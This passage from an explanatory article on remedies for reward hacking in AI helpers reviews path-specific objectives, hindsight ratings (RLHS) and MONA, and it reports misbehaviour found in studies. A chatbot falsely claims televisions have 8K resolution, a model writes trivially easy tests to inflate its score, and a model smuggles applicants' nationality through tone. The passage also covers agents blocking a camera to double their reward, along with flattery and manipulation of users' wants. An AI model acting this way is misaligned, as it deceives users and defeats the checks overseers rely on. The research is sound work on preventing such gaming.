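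The remedy also varies more than its formula suggests, because someone has to decide what to protect, and the right answer differs from proxy to proxy. The inventors of path-specific objectives call this a complicated ethical decision. It requires some idea of which effects on a person would be bad for her. This fits the narrower version of the shared-cause view, which attributes the failures to rewards that don't depend on whether a change is good for the person. Blocking a path doesn't fix that, because it treats good and bad changes alike.

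### Remedies for a single objective

Remedies designed for one proxy usually keep more of its value, because they change what the score counts instead of ignoring the helper's effects. Scoring by capacity removes the gain from unsettling someone but still rewards opening doors. Dropping the envy penalty stops the destruction without discouraging gifts. Multiplying influence by the listener's reward favours honest speakers but can also reward making the listener dependent.

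These repairs don't transfer between objectives, since a helper that infers goals has no envy penalty to drop. They can also have drawbacks. The joint objective that Yang and colleagues tried raised the bystander's reward but lowered the user's.

One proxy can also be used to repair another. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers build empowerment into the preference models used to train chatbots, because users' momentary satisfaction may not reflect longer-term effects on them. The result would depend heavily on how developers measured empowerment. Using effective empowerment as the measure would create its own incentive to make people less predictable.

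### Tests on language models

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model with a path-specific objective that protects its users' wants. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a related idea to make preference models ignore irrelevant features of an answer, such as its length. The protected feature is part of the text, so the method does not address how the answer affects a reader.

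In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues tested a remedy for the approval objective. They trained small Llama models to advise simulated shoppers who could not see the full product details. A purchase that failed to meet the shopper's needs counted as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as up to 1, depending on the price. When shoppers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their purchases fell below 0. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, although neither did.

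The remedy was to simulate what happened after the purchase and collect the rating then. Satisfaction and true value rose together, and the chatbot correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. A study with human participants also found improvements in both. This is good evidence that hindsight ratings can remove the reward for giving people false hopes. They offer less protection against changing what people want, since Bob would rate his conversion highly because by then he would be glad of it.

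*MONA* blocks more ways to exploit the reward by training a model on the reward for each step alone, so the model gains nothing by setting up a later reward. An overseer adds approval for steps that look useful for the future. In one test, a Gemini model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so its measured score was high even though its code was poor. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code, as judged by separate tests it had not seen.

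In another test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary. Nationality predicted the right answer perfectly in the artificial data. Unlike the MONA version, the ordinary learner found a way to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one.

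The method does not prevent flattery, because a model can flatter within a single answer. The researchers also acknowledge that a model could still gain by convincing the overseer that a bad step is good. Approval must also be based on someone's prediction of where a step will lead. When the researchers instead based it on the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, the hidden signals returned.

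Good foresight may be hard to supply. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied a grid world where an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. In the original results, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time, while agents trained using MONA with ideal approval never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a learned model of it. The best version still never cheated, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time. Heath thinks this is probably because it had very little training, so the result is so far only weak evidence of how well learned approval could work.

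The two remedies that researchers have tried on language models conflict. Hindsight ratings protect people from false promises by making the reward depend on outcomes, even if only simulated ones, while MONA prevents long-term scheming by keeping outcomes out of the approval. The MONA researchers discuss this conflict and recommend foresight, with other methods to deal with flattery. Hindsight looks like the better choice for a chatbot whose main fault is overselling televisions, but it could reward a chatbot for spending months changing what a user wants.
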